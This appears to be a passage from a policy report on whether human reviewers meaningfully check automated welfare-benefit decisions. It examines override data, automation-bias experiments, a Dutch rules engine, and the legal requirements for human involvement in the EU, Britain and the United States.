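The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year starts. The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early if most would bring similar gains. But families who had waited through the weekend may have been in a worse state by Monday, which would lead to more overrides even if nobody was rationing them.

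The study shows a pattern in how caseworkers used their judgement, but it did not measure whether an override left a household better housed than the default would have.

#### When rationing makes sense

A caseworker correcting a benefit usually does not have to choose between families, as she would if she had one empty apartment, because a household that qualifies by law should get its money regardless of how many others were underpaid that week. If she holds back an override because she has already made several this month, she is rationing money that the law grants to every household that qualifies.

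She may still do so if managers track her overrides. Australia's aged care department planned to monitor overrides by each assessment organisation, and Polish counsellors knew their changes were recorded. Neither system set a quota, but staff who expect questions after a certain number of overrides may act as if there were one. A family whose income collapsed at the end of the month could then be less likely to get an override than one whose income collapsed at the beginning.

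### Experiments on deference to computers

Automation bias might also make officials accept a wrong result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three Dutch experiments. Participants received advice for a hypothetical decision about teachers, and other information that should have made them doubt it. Some learned that the advice came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

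| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference to advice that matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No evidence | Yes, whichever source gave it |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The result for stereotypes is worrying because it suggests that a reviewer may correct mistakes selectively. Someone who thinks a certain group cheats might accept a wrong flag on a member of that group but question the same flag on somebody else. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shortly before the experiment had made them particularly alert to discrimination.

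These experiments compared trust in a computer with trust in an expert. People could rely too much on both, so the results do not show that civil servants review computer advice well. The participants also did not face a waiting room full of claimants or a supervisor who might question their choices. Polish staff cited both pressures, so an official could do well in the experiment and still approve nearly everything at work.

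Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic recommendations and human discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm did not have, and to react less strongly to striking events.

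Judges deciding bail have to predict what a defendant will do after release. Many benefit decisions depend instead on present facts, such as whether a woman has lost her job, which an official can check by asking for proof. Caseworkers should therefore find it easier than judges do to make good corrections. But the bail study gives reason not to assume that every override is an improvement, and it shows how much individual officials can differ.

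### Avola: software that applies the written rules

A Dutch municipality uses a system called Avola to help decide who qualifies for benefits. Avola only applies rules that its developers translated from the law and makes no predictions. Caseworkers make the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola with eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups.

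One participant, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, suggested that caseworkers might feel pressure not to disagree with Avola, because they might be short of time and might have to write a report justifying each deviation for quality assurance staff to check. The researchers did not observe this themselves, and no caseworkers took part in the study. But the situation the adviser described closely resembles what happened in Poland.

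If quality staff check only the decisions that depart from the software's result, they create a bias even if every check is fair. Caseworkers will be told of their mistake when they wrongly override the software, but probably not when they wrongly follow it. The easiest correction is to check some of the accepted results in the same way.

Staff may also trust a rules engine because it "only" applies the law. But an ombudsman's researcher raised the possibility that the official registers contain outdated information. If they do, Avola could apply the law perfectly and still refuse someone who qualifies.

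The municipality could not easily have found out how often this happens. De Troya and colleagues read its internal assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. In it, the municipality said it did not track error measures and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the researchers warned that a repeated fault could look like a series of unrelated mistakes if nobody analyses the complaints together.

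### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate does not by itself prove that an agency's software works, as the agency may claim, or that the reviewers are powerless, as critics may claim.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 10 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 9 | 8 |
| Mistaken overrides | 1 | 2 |
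| Wrong recommendations accepted | 3 | 192 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

Office A has a good model and attentive staff. In Office B, nearly one household in five gets the wrong result. The two offices' overrides look almost equally good on inspection, since 90% are correct in one and 80% in the other. The offices differ more in how often the recommendations that staff accepted were correct, and most agencies have no reason to reopen those cases.

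An agency could find the difference cheaply by having experienced staff re-examine a random 100 of the accepted cases in each office. They would expect to find about 19 mistakes in Office B and probably none in Office A. The staff would have to contact each household and decide the case before seeing the computer's answer.

Such a check would show that Office B's reviewers are missing mistakes, but not why. Other evidence could separate staff who do not notice an error from staff who notice it and leave it alone:

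- **Test cases with known errors.** The fault in Allegheny County provided these by accident. An agency could use invented files instead, without putting a real family at risk. If staff spot the errors in a test but not at work, they probably lack time or protection rather than skill.
- **Abandoned and reversed overrides.** The software could record when a caseworker starts a change and gives up, how long the justification takes, and how often a supervisor rejects it.
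- **Changes to the answers.** Many edits just before or after a result appears may mean that staff are correcting it through the data, as Polish counsellors did. Some edits will only be typing mistakes, so someone has to ask the staff.
- **Differences between caseworkers.** If people with similar cases override at very different rates, the agency should compare what happened to their claimants. The bail study suggests that a few may be much better at it than the rest.

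Staff need to trust that the agency is collecting this information to improve the system. If managers use the log to discipline people who disagree with the software, it will have the same effect as the green warning on Polish counsellors' screens.

Drawing on Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Dedyaev (2026) warns in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a reviewer may legitimise the computer's result instead of correcting it. In Office B, 192 households would be told that an official had considered their case.

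Agencies already have late-arriving records they can use to check how they handled sudden changes in a household. If a payroll feed shows in April that a woman lost her wages in March, the agency can review the decision it made in between and see whether the caseworker spoke to her, whether she mentioned the loss, and whether anyone tried to change the result. If she was never asked, the office needs better interviews. If she told the caseworker and the computer's result still stood, the office needs to find out what stopped the override.

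## What the law requires of a human reviewer

If a law requires only that an official take part, an office can comply even when its staff accept almost every wrong automated result. European and British laws are therefore meant to distinguish real involvement from a token signature, while American law on food assistance specifies who must decide. Many of the household's rights under these laws begin only when it complains, and by then the payment may have stopped.

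### Europe's limit on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing or cutting a benefit has legal effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies mostly need a law, because benefits rarely rest on a contract and someone who needs money for food has little freedom to refuse consent.

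Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for automated decisions based on a contract or consent: the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. It does not repeat the list for decisions that a law authorises, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case in December 2023 that such laws must provide at least the same rights. Article 22 therefore allows a government to let software stop a benefit before an official has looked at the case, as long as the claimant can reach an official afterwards.

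If a person is genuinely involved in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. This gives agencies a reason to add an official to the process, even one with nothing useful to do. In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities responded that an organisation cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

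### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case noted that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection. The bank could have pointed to its human decision, SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

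Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling two weeks later to software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much the software's result determined what counsellors did. In Poland, counsellors had accepted nearly every profile, so a court might well have treated the computer's result as the decision.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance on the software becomes too strong, and a percentage would be a poor test. Officials may accept 99% of results because the software is usually right, or because they never check. To tell the difference, a court would need evidence of what officials looked at and what happened when they disagreed with the software.

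It is also unclear how the ruling applies to models that only choose whom to investigate. An investigation is not a refusal, but Dutch parents the childcare model selected had to wait for any increase in their benefit. A family with no savings could reasonably argue that the delay affected them seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change would abandon the general ban on purely automated decisions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft dropped the change. A draft of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, restates the right not to be subject to such decisions but adds that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made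 it. This addition would matter more to borrowers than to benefit claimants.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

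### The AI Act's rules and their postponement

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its results, and disregard or reverse a result in a particular case.

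Article 26 also requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Australia's aged care department kept an override function in its software but told staff not to use it for decisions on levels of home care. An agency that did the same under Article 26 would struggle to show that its reviewers had the necessary authority.

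But these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies to benefit systems |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Now |
| AI Act duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Now, in a weaker form |
| AI Act duties on oversight and override (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
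| The same duties for public authorities' older systems, if the design has not changed significantly | By 2 August 2030 |

The original date for new systems was 2 August 2026. It was delayed partly because the technical standards developers would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

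A city that starts using a new benefits model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, provided the design does not change significantly. Under the original dates, the model would have had to comply from the start. The grace period also covers further copies of the same type and model, so another city could install one in 2028 and still have until August 2030.

The rule on training is weaker too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This removes a useful test for welfare agencies, because an auditor could have asked whether reviewers understood the scores in front of them.

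Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. It has not been postponed, but the article that defines high-risk systems has, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face a dispute about whether it applied.

The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. This would probably exempt calculations like Robodebt's division by 26 or South Africa's total of bank deposits, both of which harmed people without using AI. Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful in such cases because it covers automated decisions whatever the technique.

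### Britain: responsibility for the computer and involvement in the decision

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel argues that a fully automated tool with little human oversight could breach this condition. This argument is plausible for a machine-learning model whose operators cannot explain its results. It is less convincing for Universal Credit's monthly calculation, because the Act does not require anyone to examine each award.

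The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

The rules make automation easier by replacing the general restriction on automated decisions with a duty to provide safeguards. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, except where the law authorises the decision and it serves a substantial public interest. This exception could cover many decisions about disability benefits. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so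 they could set a high standard or declare that a brief check is enough.

Britain's data protection regulator says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Several of the Universal Credit cases that CPAG collected would test this standard, because human intervention does little to help a claimant with a payslip if the official cannot act on it.

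### When software takes away a discretion

English common law, which Australia, New Zealand and many other countries have inherited, has a much older rule. If Parliament gives an official a choice, the official may not give it up by following a fixed policy in every case. Lawyers call doing so fettering a discretion.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could give grants for industrial equipment but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The company lost because an authority may have a policy, even a strict one, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

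Suppose a council has the power to help residents in hardship, and its software refuses anyone with more than £1,000 in savings. A widower has £1,400 but owes all of it to an undertaker. The council can use £1,000 as a guideline, but someone must be able to consider the funeral bill. If the software has no option to approve him and staff have no other way to pay him, the council has turned its guideline into a fixed rule. The same is true if the option exists but managers never let anyone use it.

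The software used for cancellations under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework left out a choice that the Australian Parliament had created. Counsel suggests that automated benefit decisions in Britain could fail a legal challenge for the same reason, or because an official had unlawfully handed a decision to a machine.

The rule against fettering discretion does not help claimants where the law leaves no choice. Universal Credit's regulations fixed the earnings calculation, so the mothers in *Johnson* had to meet the much harder test of irrationality. Australia's aged care rules tie the funding level to the computed result, and New Zealand changed its yearly benefit reviews from a choice to a duty. A government that wants to automate can therefore avoid the rule by removing the discretion first. Removing it at least requires a public change in the law, which opponents can challenge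 before it takes effect.

### The United States: public employees and hearings

States must use civil servants for SNAP interviews and eligibility decisions. This rule protects claimants from contractors who might earn more by closing cases quickly, but it sets few requirements for how civil servants make decisions, so one who approves a computer's result in ten seconds may still comply.

The U.S. Constitution offers stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their aid. Recipients can speak in person and question witnesses against them. The official who decides must not have made the original decision, and must give reasons and identify the evidence relied on. A prior hearing would have helped people in Australia's Penalty Zone, whose payments usually stopped before anyone asked for their side.

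The Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it allowed the government to stop disability insurance before a hearing. Recipients did not have to be poor, and the judges thought medical reports could be reviewed well on paper. SNAP follows the more protective approach. A household that asks for a hearing before the notice period ends can generally keep its existing benefit until the ruling, or until its current approval expires. If it loses, it may have to repay the excess benefits, which could discourage a family without savings from asking for a hearing even when it has a good case.

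In April 2025 the White House budget office issued more general guidance on AI, memorandum M-25-21. It covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, such as access to government benefits. Federal agencies had a year to introduce testing, operator training, suitable human oversight, and timely human review or appeal where appropriate, though senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum binds federal agencies, but states run SNAP, so it does not directly govern tools such as Michigan's. For states, the main federal limits are still the civil-servant rule and the Food and Nutrition Service's guidance on automation.

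### What regulators look for in a real review

The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention covers the people involved, the technology and its design, the working process, and governance. This includes more than the reviewer's competence. A well-trained official may still accept a wrong result because the screen presents it as final or because other cases are waiting.

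In a September 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also warned against treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself. Together, the paper and the earlier European guidelines suggest that a reviewer needs competence, authority to change the result, enough time, and access to evidence beyond the computer's output.

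Time is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. If three reviewers each have seven hours a day and must together decide 630 cases a day, they have two minutes per case. That may be enough to confirm a date of birth, but not to phone an employer. Authority is harder to judge from documents. Polish counsellors, for example, had permission to change a profile but feared trouble if they did.

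Regulators' guidance helps courts interpret the law, but it is not law. A claimant who never learns that software was involved is unlikely to ask whether the reviewer had enough time.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the survey of 41 policies that Dedyaev draws on, Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, while others require that officials keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green found that these policies assume people can oversee the software, although research shows that people often follow its bad advice and reject its good advice. A government can then defend a flawed tool by pointing to the human reviewer, and blame that reviewer when the tool fails.

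Green proposes instead that an agency be required, before it uses an algorithm, to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would probably have stopped Robodebt earlier than better-trained reviewers could have, because officials would have had to defend income averaging in public. It would also have required Australia's aged care department to test its finished algorithm before making its decisions final.

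However, some evidence favours the reviewers, such as the Allegheny County workers' resistance to wrong risk scores. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in these systems can not only correct mistakes but also give reasons, treat someone with dignity or slow down a harmful process. The paper argues that lawmakers should decide which of these jobs a person is supposed to do, and then design the system around it.

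Johann Laux shares many of Green's doubts but would improve the institutions around reviewers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, he proposes measures such as collective decisions and limited terms for overseers, so that nobody has to rely on one official's good judgement.

Green's argument is most persuasive for predictions, where a reviewer may have no more information than the model uses. It is weaker when the missing fact is an injury or a loan, because an official can learn it by asking. Approving a tool in advance does not help an agency detect an illness that begins later. Approval can also be hasty, as when New Zealand's Parliament widened the use of automated benefit decisions under urgency. An agency should have to justify the tool before using it and still employ someone who can correct its results.

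### Evidence and the outcome of challenges

A claimant may also need evidence about how the system reached its result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields including government benefits, housing and employment. Stewart classed challengers as having full access if they obtained the input data, the results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and counted a court victory, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success.

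| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with at least some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases. The lower rate for full access comes from six cases against online platforms, which an American law shields from liability. The only successful challenge without access involved California's unemployment agency, which restored people's accounts after political pressure.

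Stewart rightly rejects a causal reading. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them, so a case's strength could explain both the access and the win. Suppose there are 50 strong cases that win 90% of the time and 50 weak ones that win 10% of the time, whether or not the challengers see any evidence. If 45 of the strong cases but only 5 of the weak ones get access, the success rate will be 82% with access and 18% without it.

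The way Stewart classified the cases could also exaggerate the link. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial access, and those with only a general complaint as having none. A well-argued case was therefore more likely to fall into the group with access. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and a second table in the study lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11.

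More of the cases without access were ongoing than resolved. If all 17 of those ongoing cases succeeded and all 31 ongoing cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72% respectively. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on undecided cases. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases with access, so the sample is a poor guide to what would happen if an ordinary claimant received the same documents.

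The study gives a reason to doubt that explanations are enough. Four groups of challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. Four groups are too few to prove much, but the doubt is reasonable because someone who learns that her income was too high still cannot tell whether the agency added it up correctly.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system. Within 30 days of a decision, they could ask for up to 50 tests, choosing some of the inputs to change and seeing whether the result changed. The EU's Court of Justice has moved a little in this direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, it said that a company could explain a score by showing how different data would have changed the result. Unlike Stewart's proposal, this would leave the choice of examples to the company.

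Such a test could have helped the South African woman whose uncle lent her R700. SASSA's standard reason did not identify the deposit that made her lose the grant, but she could have found it by removing one deposit at a time. The test could not have shown that the money was a loan. She would have needed to submit her uncle's message to someone with the power to accept it, which the High Court's order would allow if it is upheld on appeal.
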